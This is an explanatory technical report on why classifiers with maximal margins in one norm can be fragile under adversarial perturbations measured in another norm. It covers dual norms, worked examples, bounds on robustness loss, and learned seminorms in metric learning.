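# Norm mismatch: why a margin-maximising classifier can look fragile under attacks measured in another norm

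## Margins, norms and attacks

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its decision boundary is the surface where the assigned class changes, and its margin is, roughly, the distance from that surface to the nearest training example. Researchers have sought large margins since at least 1995, when Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik published the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the plane farthest from the nearest point of either. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Adversarial examples became a research field around 2014, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that highly accurate neural networks could fail on images with changes too small for a person to notice.

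Some training methods provably drive a classifier towards the largest possible margin, yet a classifier with a maximal margin can still fail after a tiny change to its input. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, for example, analyse the maximum margins that Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, approaches on data that a flat boundary can separate. A large margin and a tiny successful attack are compatible when they are measured in different norms. The proof might use ordinary Euclidean length, while the attack is measured by the largest change to any single pixel value. With thousands of pixel values, the two measurements of the same change can differ by a factor of more than fifty.

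### Output and distance

A linear classifier computes w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of x, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. The classifier returns class +1 if w·x + b is positive and −1 if it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0, a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

For an example with true class y, the output margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is correct. For networks with many classes, the corresponding quantity is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) lists this quantity as the "class margin" or "logit margin" and distinguishes it from the "input margin", which is a distance.

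The distinction between the output margin and the distance to the boundary matters because the output margin has no fixed scale. Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every output by ten. The boundary stays where it was, since 10(w·x + b) is zero exactly where w·x + b is zero, and the classifier makes the same decision on every input. The distance to the boundary, meaning the length of the smallest input change that flips the decision, therefore does not change. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reserves the bare word "margin" for this distance and calls the input change itself the "shortest successful perturbation".

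"Shortest" has no meaning, though, until someone says how to measure length.

### Norms and their duals

A norm is a rule that gives every vector a length. The length is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For a change δ with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d, three norms do most of the work in this field:

- ℓ1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, the total amount of change.
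- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the Euclidean length.
- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any one coordinate.

The vector (3, −4) has length 7 in ℓ1, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞. A seminorm is like a norm, except that it can give some non-zero vectors length zero. One example is |δ₁|, which ignores every other coordinate. Another is ‖Aδ‖₂ when the matrix A sends some directions to zero, which can easily happen when A is a feature map fitted to data.

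The norm used to measure changes to the input determines the norm to use for the weights. A change δ shifts the output of a linear classifier by w·δ, and the dual norm of w is the largest shift that a change of length at most 1 can cause. Under ℓ∞, every coordinate can move by up to 1, so the most effective change moves each one by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign and shifts the output by |w₁| + … + |w_d|, which is ‖w‖₁. Under ℓ1, the most effective change moves only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight and shifts the output by ‖w‖∞. Under ℓ2, it points along w and shifts the output by ‖w‖₂. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In general, ℓp and ℓq are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

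### The distance formula

Almost everything about norm mismatch in linear classifiers follows from one formula. In any norm, the distance from x to the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_*

where ‖w‖_* is the dual of the norm that measures the change.

Let s = w·x + b be the classifier's output at x. A change δ moves x onto the boundary exactly when w·δ = −s. A change of length ‖δ‖ can shift the output by at most ‖w‖_* × ‖δ‖ (for ℓp norms this is Hölder's inequality), so reaching the boundary takes a change of length at least |s| / ‖w‖_*. A change of this length is also enough. Let u be a change of length 1 that shifts the output by the maximum, so that w·u = ‖w‖_*, and let δ = −(s / ‖w‖_*)u. Then w·δ = −s and ‖δ‖ = |s| / ‖w‖_*. Any further step in the same direction flips the decision.

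The result dates back to at least 1997, when Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* used an explicit formula for projecting a point onto a plane in an arbitrary norm to build a method for separating two sets of points. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) prove the ℓp version in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. Multiplying the weights by ten does not change the distance, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

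For w = (3, −4), b = −3 and the point x = (2, −1), the output is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7.

| Norm that measures the change | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | A smallest change that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ‖w‖∞ = 4 | 7/4 = 1.75 | (0, +1.75) |
| ℓ2 | ‖w‖₂ = 5 | 7/5 = 1.4 | (−0.84, +1.12) |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ = 7 | 7/7 = 1 | (−1, +1) |

The same point has three distances to the same boundary, one for each norm, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary differs between norms. The smallest ℓ1 change alters only the coordinate with the larger weight. The smallest ℓ∞ change moves both coordinates by the same amount, each against the sign of its weight.

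### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

The attack norm measures the size of an adversarial change, and the radius ε is the largest size the attacker may use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines an adversarial example for x at radius ε as a point x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that the classifier gets wrong. In the example above, an attacker with radius 1.2 can flip the decision under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm.

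Robust accuracy is the share of test points that a classifier still gets right after the worst change within a stated norm and radius ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines it equivalently as the share of points whose smallest misclassifying change is longer than ε. For a linear classifier, the distance formula gives the length of that change exactly. Neural networks have no such formula, so evaluators run iterative searches that follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. Any successful change these searches find is real, but they can miss one that exists, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true figure, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out.

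Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each training example it looks for the change within the radius that raises the loss (the numerical penalty for errors) the most, and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered example:

minimise over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y).

Adversarial training requires choosing the norm and the radius ε beforehand. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes the two extremes of the radius. At ε = 0, the method is ordinary training. At a very large ε, every possible input lies within reach of every training point, so the model can do no better than predict the most frequent class for every input.

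Much of the literature measures attacks in ℓ∞, which *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) calls the norm most used in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, the usual radius is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps.

### The same change in thousands of dimensions

In two dimensions, the three distances in the table differ by less than a factor of two, but the differences can be much larger in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 coordinates. Shifting every coordinate by 8/255, about 0.031, produces a change with an ℓ∞ length of 0.031, an ℓ2 length of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, and an ℓ1 length of about 96. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 has length 1 in all three norms. This single-value change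 is about 32 times larger than the whole-image shift in ℓ∞, but it is smaller in ℓ2 and almost a hundred times smaller in ℓ1. Because the norm determines which change is smaller, rescaling the radii cannot remove the mismatch.

The effect on a classifier depends on how it spreads its weights. Consider two linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, both with weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, and for each a point at ℓ2 distance 1 from its boundary. One classifier has a single non-zero weight, so its ‖w‖₁ is 1 and the point is also at ℓ∞ distance 1, far outside the usual attack radius of 8/255. The other has 3,072 weights of equal size, each about 0.018. Its ‖w‖₁ is √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so the point is at ℓ∞ distance 1/55.4 ≈ 0.018, or 4.6/255. An attack of radius 8/255 can cross this boundary unless the limits of the pixel range block it. Zhao explains that an ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε can shift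 the output by ε‖w‖₁, so many small weights can together produce a large shift.

The second classifier may well have the largest Euclidean margin that any linear classifier achieves on its training data, yet that margin does not protect it against the standard attack. In d dimensions, an ℓ2 margin of m guarantees an ℓ∞ distance of only m/√d. For this bound alone to guarantee safety from every ℓ∞ change of size 8/255, a classifier of CIFAR-10 images would need an ℓ2 margin above 1.74.

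An example built on work by Prescott and colleagues shows the same thing for a whole distribution of points. They consider data from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, independently in each coordinate) in 784 dimensions and a region of errors that holds half the data, and ask how many points lie inside the region or within ℓ∞ distance 1 of it. The smallest possible share is 84%, which occurs when the region has a flat boundary whose weight vector has one non-zero entry. If the same Euclidean length is spread evenly over all 784 weights, ‖w‖₁ becomes 28, and the formula puts practically every point inside the region or within ℓ∞ distance 1 of it. Yet the points have the same distribution of ℓ2 distances to both boundaries.

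Attacks measured in the same norm can take different forms. Scionis and colleagues associate ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with dense changes spread over the input and ℓ1 with sparse ones, but an ℓ1 budget limits only the total change. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to any single coordinate in three established ℓ1 attacks, keeping the total budget the same. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, attacks with a cap of 32/255 or lower kept a median of 97% of their original success rate, while the median size of the largest single change fell by 80%. These models had ordinary training; results for adversarially trained models were less uniform. The ℓ1 formula gives a sparse change against a linear classifier, but networks are often also vulnerable to ℓ1 changes that are much more diffuse.

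### Which vector the norm applies to

The phrase "ℓp margin" is ambiguous because the distance formula has one norm for input changes and another for weights, and papers use the phrase for both. In this report, the margin norm is the norm or seminorm on inputs in which a classifier's smallest distance to its boundary is as large as possible. The weight norm is the dual of the margin norm and measures w in the denominator of the formula. Norm mismatch means that the margin norm and the attack norm differ.

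Fan and Szepesvári label their margins by the weight norm. Their "max-norm margin" is the smallest output margin on the training set divided by ‖w‖∞, which makes it an ℓ1 distance on inputs. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) labels margins by the input norm instead, so γ^p is the smallest ℓp distance from a point to the boundary. In the worked example with output 7, the "∞" margin is 1.75 under the first convention and 1 under the second. It would be a mistake to infer that an algorithm protects against ℓ∞ attacks because it maximises the "max-norm margin", since that margin is an ℓ1 distance.

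Even a single paper can be inconsistent about which norm it means. *On ℓp-Support Vector Machines and Multidimensional Kernels* (Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía, 2020) introduces its method as one that measures distances in an ℓp norm, but then correctly gives the margin as 2/‖w‖_p when the distance is ℓq. Faghri and colleagues correctly use the dual norm in their general theorem that, for linear classifiers, maximal margin and maximal robustness in the same norm coincide. Directly below it, they describe the distance to the boundary as the output divided by plain ‖w‖, which is right for ℓ2 but wrong for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. When a paper names a margin after a norm, that norm may apply either to w or to the distance between points. If it applies to w, the margin protects the classifier against perturbations measured in the dual norm.

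## When maximising the margin is the same as maximising robustness

The general theorem that Faghri and colleagues give for linear classifiers, under which maximal margin and maximal robustness in the same norm coincide, is an equivalence between three optimisation problems. They credit it to Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues, who work on robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up in the worst case within a stated set. Fix an attack norm ‖·‖ and write ‖·‖_* for its dual. Suppose that the training points (xᵢ, yᵢ) include both classes and are linearly separable, meaning that some plane puts every point on its correct side. Then the following classifiers coincide, up to the scale of w and b:

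- The maximally robust classifier keeps every training point in its correct class under all changes of length up to ε, for the largest possible ε.
- The maximum-margin classifier has the largest possible value of minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) among classifiers with ‖w‖_* ≤ 1.
- The minimum-norm classifier has the smallest ‖w‖_* among classifiers with yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

Unlike adversarial training, the minimum-norm problem has no loss function, and its solution determines the radius ε. When ‖·‖_* is the ℓ2 norm, this problem is the ordinary support vector machine for separable data.

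### The proof and its three conditions

Start with one training point x of class y and a change δ. Because the classifier is linear, the output margin after the change is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

The second term does not involve x, so the same δ has the same effect wherever it starts. By the definition of the dual norm, the most harmful change of length ε lowers the output margin by exactly ε‖w‖_*. The classifier therefore gets every training point right under every change of length up to ε exactly when

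yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > ε‖w‖_* for every i.

The proof needs linearity here. In a non-linear network, the effect of a change to the input depends on the starting point, so the worst case no longer reduces to a single number such as ‖w‖_*.

The weights cannot all be zero, since a classifier with w = 0 gives every input the same class and the data contain two. So it is safe to divide by ‖w‖_*:

ε < minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖_*.

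By the distance formula, the right-hand side is the smallest distance from a training point to the boundary, measured in the attack norm. The classifier withstands every radius below this distance but fails at the distance itself, because an attack can then move the nearest point onto the boundary. The "largest" ε is therefore strictly a limit, and maximising it means maximising the ratio on the right.

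Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the ratio of the smallest output margin to ‖w‖_*, so we can choose any convenient scale. If we scale so that ‖w‖_* = 1, the ratio equals the smallest output margin, and maximising it is the maximum-margin problem. (Allowing ‖w‖_* ≤ 1 gives the same result, because scaling up a classifier with a positive margin and ‖w‖_* < 1 always increases its margin.) If we instead scale so that the smallest output margin is 1, the ratio equals 1/‖w‖_*, so maximising it means minimising ‖w‖_*.

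This last choice works only if the data are separable. If no plane separates them, the smallest output margin is never positive, so rescaling w and b cannot bring it to 1. The minimum-norm problem then has no solution, and the maximum-margin problem has the useless solution w = 0, b = 0.

The norms have to match at only one step of the argument. The dual of the attack norm, ‖w‖_*, appears in the denominator, so the argument extends to the minimum-norm problem only if that problem minimises the same ‖w‖_*. A method that minimises some other norm of w still solves all three problems, but for a different attack, so every margin maximiser is maximally robust against attacks measured in its own margin norm.

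*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) pairs the norm that a support vector machine penalises with the norm that measures uncertainty about the inputs. The standard machine penalises ‖w‖₂ and matches ℓ2 uncertainty. The "infinity-norm" machine penalises ‖w‖∞ and matches ℓ1 uncertainty. The "1-norm" machine penalises ‖w‖₁ and matches ℓ∞ uncertainty, so it is the one suited to defending against ℓ∞ attacks.

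Faghri and colleagues tested the pairs on synthetic data. They drew points with 100 coordinates from a Gaussian distribution, labelled them with a random plane, and trained linear classifiers with a very small penalty on one norm of the weights. By a known theorem, such a classifier approaches the maximum margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. The ℓ1 penalty gave the largest radius against ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ2 penalty against ℓ2 attacks, and the ℓ∞ penalty against ℓ1 attacks. The gaps between methods widened as the ratio of coordinates to training points grew, up to 32 in their runs, as expected, since fewer points leave more separating planes to choose from.

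The maximally robust classifier need not be unique, and classifiers that are equally robust in one norm can differ in another. Take the two points y·(1, 1), one for each class. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both put the points at ℓ∞ distance 1 from the boundary, the most any classifier can achieve. In ℓ2 the distances are 1 and 1.414, respectively.

### Growing balls around the data

The equivalence can be seen geometrically by drawing a ball of radius ε around every training point. Each ball contains all points within ε in the attack norm, so in two dimensions it is a disc for ℓ2, a square for ℓ∞ and a diamond for ℓ1. As ε grows, the last plane that still fits between the balls of the two classes is the maximally robust classifier. Discs and squares of the same radius touch the plane in different places, so the plane's tilt can depend on the norm.

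The radius beyond which no plane can separate the balls around the training points is a property of the data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, call it γ_q when the attack norm is ℓq. If an attacker moves every training point by less than γ_q, some plane still separates the two classes. Above γ_q, the attacker can move the points so that no plane does, so no training method can make a linear classifier robust to attacks of that size.

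*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) proves that the choice of algorithm no longer matters when a method trains against ℓp changes of size exactly ε*, the training set's ℓp margin. At that radius, any plane that fits between the two classes' ℓp balls around the training points is a maximum-margin plane. At smaller radii, many planes fit, and an algorithm's preference for some other norm can determine which one it chooses.

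### Data that no plane separates

Real classes often overlap, in which case a support vector machine minimises the total hinge loss, the sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) over the training points, plus a penalty c‖w‖ for some chosen norm. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) shows that this is still exactly equivalent to maximising robustness, because the penalised sum equals the largest total hinge loss an adversary can cause by moving the training points, when the lengths of the moves, measured in the dual norm, add up to at most c.

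If the data are inseparable, every plane has at least one point on its wrong side or on the plane itself. Moving that point further the wrong way raises its hinge loss by up to ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so an adversary who uses the whole budget c on it can raise the total loss by c‖w‖. Splitting the budget among several points cannot do better, since no point's loss rises faster.

So the pairing of dual norms still holds without separability, but the adversary has a single budget for the whole training set, whereas an attacker who makes adversarial examples can perturb each input by up to ε. The worst-case loss under that second attack is the sum of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖_*), with the weight norm inside every term. Faghri and colleagues point out that this makes the problem harder to solve than one with the penalty outside. The two problems generally have different solutions, so on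 overlapping data, penalising the dual norm of w favours robustness to attacks in the matching norm but does not generally give the most robust classifier for a given ε.

### One hundred weak coordinates

Now suppose the norms differ. Inputs have 101 coordinates, and there are two training points x = y·(1, 0.1, …, 0.1), one for each class y = ±1. The first coordinate strongly indicates the class, and each of the other hundred weakly indicates the same class. The two points are negatives of each other, so the best constant b is zero, since any other value moves the plane towards one of them.

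The ℓ2 maximum-margin weights are proportional to the positive point, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With w = (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), the output at that point is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2. The weight norms are ‖w‖∞ = 1, ‖w‖₂ = √2 and ‖w‖₁ = 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. Dividing the output by each norm in turn gives distances to the decision boundary of 2 in ℓ1, 1.414 in ℓ2 and 0.182 in ℓ∞.

A classifier with weights (1, 0, …, 0) uses only the strong coordinate. Its output is 1 and all three weight norms are 1, so the distance to the decision boundary is 1 in every norm. No linear classifier does better in ℓ∞, because the output w·x is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest coordinate of x, which is 1. Weighting all 101 coordinates equally is best against ℓ1 attacks.

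| Weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, …, 1), best in ℓ1 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.109 |
| (1, 0.1, …, 0.1), best in ℓ2 | 2 | 1.414 | 0.182 |
| (1, 0, …, 0), best in ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three classifiers label the training data correctly, and each is the most robust linear classifier in one of the three norms. The classifier that is most robust in ℓ2 is 41% more robust than the single-weight classifier in that norm, but the single-weight classifier is 5.5 times as robust in ℓ∞.

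Two attacks show the reversal. If the attacker lowers every coordinate of the positive point by 0.2, an ℓ∞ change of length 0.2, the point becomes (0.8, −0.1, …, −0.1). The single-weight classifier outputs 0.8 and is still right. The ℓ2 winner outputs 0.8 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.2 and is wrong, because all hundred weak coordinates have changed sign. If the attacker instead lowers only the first coordinate, by 1.2, an ℓ2 change of length 1.2, the single-weight classifier outputs −0.2 and is wrong. The ℓ2 winner outputs −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 and is right, as it would be after any other ℓ2 change of that length.

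Reporting a single number for "the margin" would hide all of this. Testing only at a small radius would too, because all three classifiers withstand every attack on the training points at ℓ∞ radius 0.1.

### How much a mismatch can cost

In the example, the ℓ2-optimal classifier achieves 18% of the best possible ℓ∞ distance. This fraction has a lower bound that depends only on the number of coordinates d.

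Write D₂(w) and D∞(w) for a classifier's smallest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance over the training points. For every weight vector, ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂. These norms are the denominators of the two distances, so

D₂(w)/√d ≤ D∞(w) ≤ D₂(w).

Let u be the weights of the ℓ2-optimal classifier and v those of the ℓ∞-optimal one. Then

D∞(u) ≥ D₂(u)/√d ≥ D₂(v)/√d ≥ D∞(v)/√d.

The outer steps use the inequality above, and the middle step holds because u has the largest ℓ2 distance of all. So the ℓ2-optimal classifier keeps at least 1/√d of the best ℓ∞ distance. This bound is about 10% with 101 coordinates and 1.8% with the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. The same argument with the norms swapped shows that the ℓ∞-optimal classifier keeps at least 1/√d of the best ℓ2 distance; in the example it keeps 71%. Between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ the guaranteed fraction is 1/d instead of 1/√d, because ‖w‖₁ can be d times ‖w‖∞.

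Weak coordinates come close to this floor because squaring shrinks small numbers, while plain summing does not. In the ℓ2 margin, each weak coordinate counts by its square, 0.01. A hundred of them add up to 1, as much as the strong coordinate, so the ℓ2-optimal classifier relies on them for half of its output. An ℓ∞ attacker's effect on the output depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The weak weights sum to 10 and the strong one is 1, so the weak coordinates account for ten elevenths of the change the attacker can make.

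The effect needs weak coordinates of the right size. With k coordinates of value a beside the strong one, the ℓ2-optimal classifier has ℓ∞ distance

(1 + ka²) / (1 + ka),

while the best possible is 1 for any a up to 1. For k = 100, the formula gives 0.505 at a = 0.01, 0.182 at a = 0.1 and 0.510 at a = 0.5. Very faint coordinates get too little weight to do much harm, and strong ones take a large change to overturn. The damage peaks in between, where a = 1/(1 + √d) and d = k + 1. At that point the distance is 2/(1 + √d), just under twice the 1/√d floor. For 101 coordinates this happens at a = 0.0905, so the value of 0.1 in the example is almost the most harmful one.

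No separable dataset does worse than this, so one strong coordinate with many equal weak ones is the worst case. Let p be the shortest vector in ℓ2 length that joins the convex hulls of the two classes, where a class's convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of its points. The ℓ2-optimal plane cuts p in half at a right angle, and its ℓ∞ distance is ‖p‖₂² / (2‖p‖₁). Any other separating plane must also pass between the two ends of p, and each end is at least as far from the plane as the nearest training point. The ends are only ‖p‖∞ apart in ℓ∞, so no classifier's ℓ∞ distance exceeds ‖p‖∞/2. The ℓ2-optimal classifier therefore keeps at least ‖p‖₂² / (‖p‖₁‖p‖∞) of the best possible ℓ∞ distance. This fraction reaches its minimum, 2/(1 + √d), when p has one large coordinate and equal small ones. For CIFAR-10 images that is 3.5%, a loss of up to 28-fold.

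### Training points only

The equivalence concerns distances from the training points. If the margin in the attack norm is γ, then every input closer than γ to a training point gets that point's class. The theorem gives no guarantee for other inputs. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints ensure perfect accuracy only near the training set.

In the 101-coordinate example, suppose a test point of class +1 has 0.1 in every weak coordinate, but noise has pushed its first coordinate down to −0.05. The classifier with weights (1, 0, …, 0), which is the most robust possible against ℓ∞ attacks on the training data, misclassifies this point even without an attack. The ℓ2-optimal classifier gets it right, with an output of 0.95.

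In high dimensions, test points usually lie far outside the protected region. Consider 1,000 training points from a standard Gaussian distribution in 8,000 dimensions, with classes given by the sign of the first coordinate. Two independent points are typically about 126 apart in ℓ2. The smallest output margin cannot exceed the mean, so the ℓ2 margin of a plane through the origin is at most the length of the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, which is about 2.9 here. The theorem therefore covers only balls of radius less than 3 around the training points, and nearly every test point is about 120 units from all of these balls.

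Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied this distribution in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They trained linear classifiers against ℓ∞ changes of size 0.1, with a ridge penalty λ‖w‖₂². As λ goes to zero, the classifier approaches the one with the largest ℓ2 margin on the attacked training data. Once the classifier withstood every training attack, lowering λ much further kept raising this margin but substantially increased the test error, both with and without attacks. Stopping gradient descent early also helped.

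Label noise cannot explain the result, because the labels had none. However, the training attacks could push about 8% of the points across the true boundary, which amounts to a kind of noise. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with attacks that could not cross the boundary, and the maximum-margin classifier still did worse than the penalised one.

Their explanation, a conjecture backed by simulations, again involves the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The true rule uses one coordinate. Its average margin over the attacked training points is large, but its smallest margin is small because some points fall near the true boundary. In 8,000 dimensions the training points are almost at right angles to one another, so a classifier can increase the smallest margins only by spreading weight over many coordinates. That raises ‖w‖₁ relative to ‖w‖₂ and makes the classifier more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks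 on new points. The ridge penalty favours a large average margin instead, and in the simulations it produced sparser weights that were closer to the true rule.

These classifiers use ℓ∞ for the attack and ℓ2 for the margin, but this mismatch may not fully explain the pattern. Donhauser and colleagues also find it in linear regression, where the model predicts a number, with ℓ2 as the only norm. Among the weight vectors that fit noiseless training data exactly, they took the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm and attacked it on test points with ℓ2 changes at right angles to the true weights. A ridge penalty strong enough to prevent an exact fit gave a lower error under attack. Such attacks exploit only the part of the learned weights at right angles to the true ones, and the penalty shrinks that part faster than it distorts the rest.

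## Margins measured in a learned seminorm

Training often determines how a classifier measures length as well as where it puts the boundary. A classifier may learn a feature map from data and then separate the classes by a Euclidean margin on the features. An attacker changes the input, though, and a small change to the input can be a large change in the features. The margin norm and the attack norm can therefore differ even when one is Euclidean length on the features and the other is Euclidean length on the input.

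The simplest classifier of this kind is

f(x) = u·Ax + b.

The matrix A, fitted to data, maps an input x to features Ax, and u holds one weight for each feature. Because u·Ax = (Aᵀu)·x, the classifier is still linear in the input, with weights w = Aᵀu.

### From feature distances to input distances

A support vector machine trained on the features chooses u and b to maximise the smallest Euclidean distance from the training features to the boundary. The features Ax of an input x lie at distance |u·Ax + b| / ‖u‖₂ from the boundary. A change δ to the input moves the features by Aδ, a distance of ‖Aδ‖₂, which is the learned seminorm ‖δ‖_M with M = AᵀA.

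The feature distance equals the seminorm distance if some change to the input moves the features along u, straight towards the boundary. This requires u to have the form Aδ. The maximum-margin u always does, because any part of u perpendicular to every possible feature change would lengthen u without improving the separation. So maximising the Euclidean margin on the features also maximises the smallest distance to the boundary in the learned seminorm. The matching norm of w is the length ‖u‖₂ of the shortest u for which w = Aᵀu.

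A Euclidean attacker faces a different distance:

|u·Ax + b| / ‖Aᵀu‖₂.

The numerator is the same, but the denominator now includes A. If A stretches a direction twenty-fold, an input change of length 0.1 in that direction moves the features by 2, so an attacker can move the features far with a small perturbation. If a direction lies in the null space of A, meaning A sends it to zero, no change in that direction alters the output, however large.

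### A twenty-fold stretch

Suppose the feature map is A = diag(1, 20) and there are two training points x = ±(1, 0.1), one for each class. Their features are ±(1, 2), so the maximum-margin weights on the features are u = (1, 2) and the margin in feature space is √5 ≈ 2.24. The input weights are Aᵀu = (1, 40), and the output at the positive point is 1 + 4 = 5, so its Euclidean distance to the boundary in input space is 5/√1601 ≈ 0.125.

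The best Euclidean classifier ignores A and uses weights (1, 0.1). Its distance is the length of x, which is 1.005.

| Classifier | Distance in the learned seminorm | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin on the features, w = (1, 40) | 2.24 | 0.125 |
| Maximum margin on the inputs, w = (1, 0.1) | 1.01 | 1.005 |

Training on the features more than doubles the seminorm margin and cuts the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary by a factor of eight. The shortest Euclidean attack on the positive point is about (−0.003, −0.125), which moves the second coordinate from 0.1 to −0.025 and barely changes the first. Its length in the learned seminorm is about 2.50, which is more than the margin of 2.24, so the attack does not contradict the margin guarantee.

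We can't infer anything about Euclidean robustness from the number 2.24 alone, because multiplying A by 1,000 would raise it to 2,236 without moving the boundary.

Accuracy can also require a large stretch, so a large stretch is not necessarily a training error. This happens, for example, with Gaussian classes whose noise is much weaker in some directions than in others.

### How much the stretch can cost

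Suppose A is invertible. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. If σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest of them, then for every change δ

σ_min ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ σ_max ‖δ‖₂.

D_M and D₂ are a classifier's smallest distances from a training point to the decision boundary, measured in the learned seminorm and in ℓ2. The inequality holds for every change that reaches the boundary, so D_M/σ_max ≤ D₂ ≤ D_M/σ_min. The chain of inequalities that limited the loss between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ applies here too, with 1/σ_max and 1/σ_min in place of 1/√d and 1. So maximising the margin in the learned seminorm gives a Euclidean margin at most r = σ_max/σ_min times smaller than the largest achievable one. In the example, r is 20 and the actual loss is a factor of about 8.

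The true worst case is roughly half as bad as this bound. For two points ±x, the seminorm-optimal input weights point along Mx and the Euclidean-optimal ones along x. The seminorm-optimal classifier keeps a fraction of the largest possible Euclidean margin equal to the cosine of the angle between these directions. Kantorovich's inequality implies that this cosine is at least 2r/(1 + r²), which is about 10% for r = 20, and the points ±(1, 0.05) attain it. The same lower bound holds for any separable data, by the convex-hull argument used earlier for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with the shortest vector between the hulls now measured in the learned seminorm.

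No such floor exists when A has a null space. The null space protects against changes within it, but it can remove the features that would have kept the classes far apart. Suppose the points are ±(1, 0.1) and A keeps only the second coordinate. An attacker then gains nothing by changing the first coordinate, but the classifier has to rely on the second, so the points are at Euclidean distance 0.1 from its boundary. With points ±(1, 0.001) the distance would be 0.001, while a classifier that could use both coordinates would still achieve about 1.

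### Nearest neighbours under a learned metric

Metric learning fits the matrix M directly, so that examples of the same class lie close together and examples of different classes lie far apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier then gives each new input the class of the closest training point, or the majority class among the closest few. Many of these methods enforce a margin between same-class and different-class distances. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*, point out that this margin need not give robustness, because the learned metric can magnify a tiny change to the input enough to give it a different nearest neighbour.

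The linear formula covers this case too. Take an input x, a training point p of its own class and a training point q of another class. The input switches from p to q where the two are equally far away in the learned seminorm. The difference between the squared distances, ‖x − q‖²_M − ‖x − p‖²_M, is linear in x, with input weights 2M(p − q). The Euclidean distance from x to the switching point is therefore

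(‖x − q‖²_M − ‖x − p‖²_M) / (2‖M(p − q)‖₂).

For the two points of the example, with x = p, the distance is again 20/160 = 0.125. Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss whenever this distance falls below a target. They measure it in the original input space even when they learn the metric on a compressed version of the data.

*Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds its training objective from the same formula. To change a nearest-neighbour decision, an attacker must move the input closer to some point q of another class than to every point p of the correct class. For each q, the p that requires the largest change gives a lower bound on the size of the attack, and the smallest of these bounds over all q holds for any successful attack. The method adjusts M to increase an approximation of this bound on the training data.

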